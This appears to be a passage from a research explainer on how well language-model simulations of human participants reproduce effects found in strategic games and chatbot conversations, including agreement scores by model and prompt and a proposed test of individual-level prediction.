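The researchers also scored how well the simulated and human evidence agreed on whether each effect exists and in which direction, with 1 meaning complete agreement. On the strategic games, scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, and GPT-5 Nano with demographic details scored highest. A longer description could lower the score. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.45 with demographic details alone to 0.20 with a life story, even though the life story gave it the best score of all on individual judgement (0.67).

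Half of the directions were right, so the simulations contain some information about human effects. But a researcher with only the simulation couldn't tell which ones were right. The simulation could still help in choosing which experiments to run with people.

A simulation can also miss an effect by behaving the same way in both conditions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found this in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after the chatbot challenged their opinion and 8.2% of the time after it agreed. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came close to the real difference between the two rates but pushed back far too often.

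### Simulating one particular participant

The studies of prompted models compare groups, even when each simulated participant has a real person's details. In the study by Liu and colleagues, adding demographic details raised the overall agreement score by only 0.034 on average, and adding a life story made almost no difference. We don't know whether a simulated 40-year-old teacher played more like the real teacher than like anyone else in the experiment.

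Past choices are probably a better guide to how someone plays than their age or job. If the example game is typical, level-1 players choose the level-1 option 73% of the time and level-2 players 15% of the time. Over ten such games, a level-1 player would choose it about seven times and a level-2 player once or twice, so a model could usually tell them apart. The model would still often be wrong about the level-1 player's next choice.

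Researchers could use the data collected by Zhu and colleagues, in which most people played 20 games, to test whether a language model predicts how an individual plays or only how the average player does. They could give the model ten of a person's choices and ask it to predict the other ten, then replace the ten it was given with someone else's choices in the same games and ask it to predict the first person's other ten again. If the predictions were equally accurate both times, the model would be predicting the average player.
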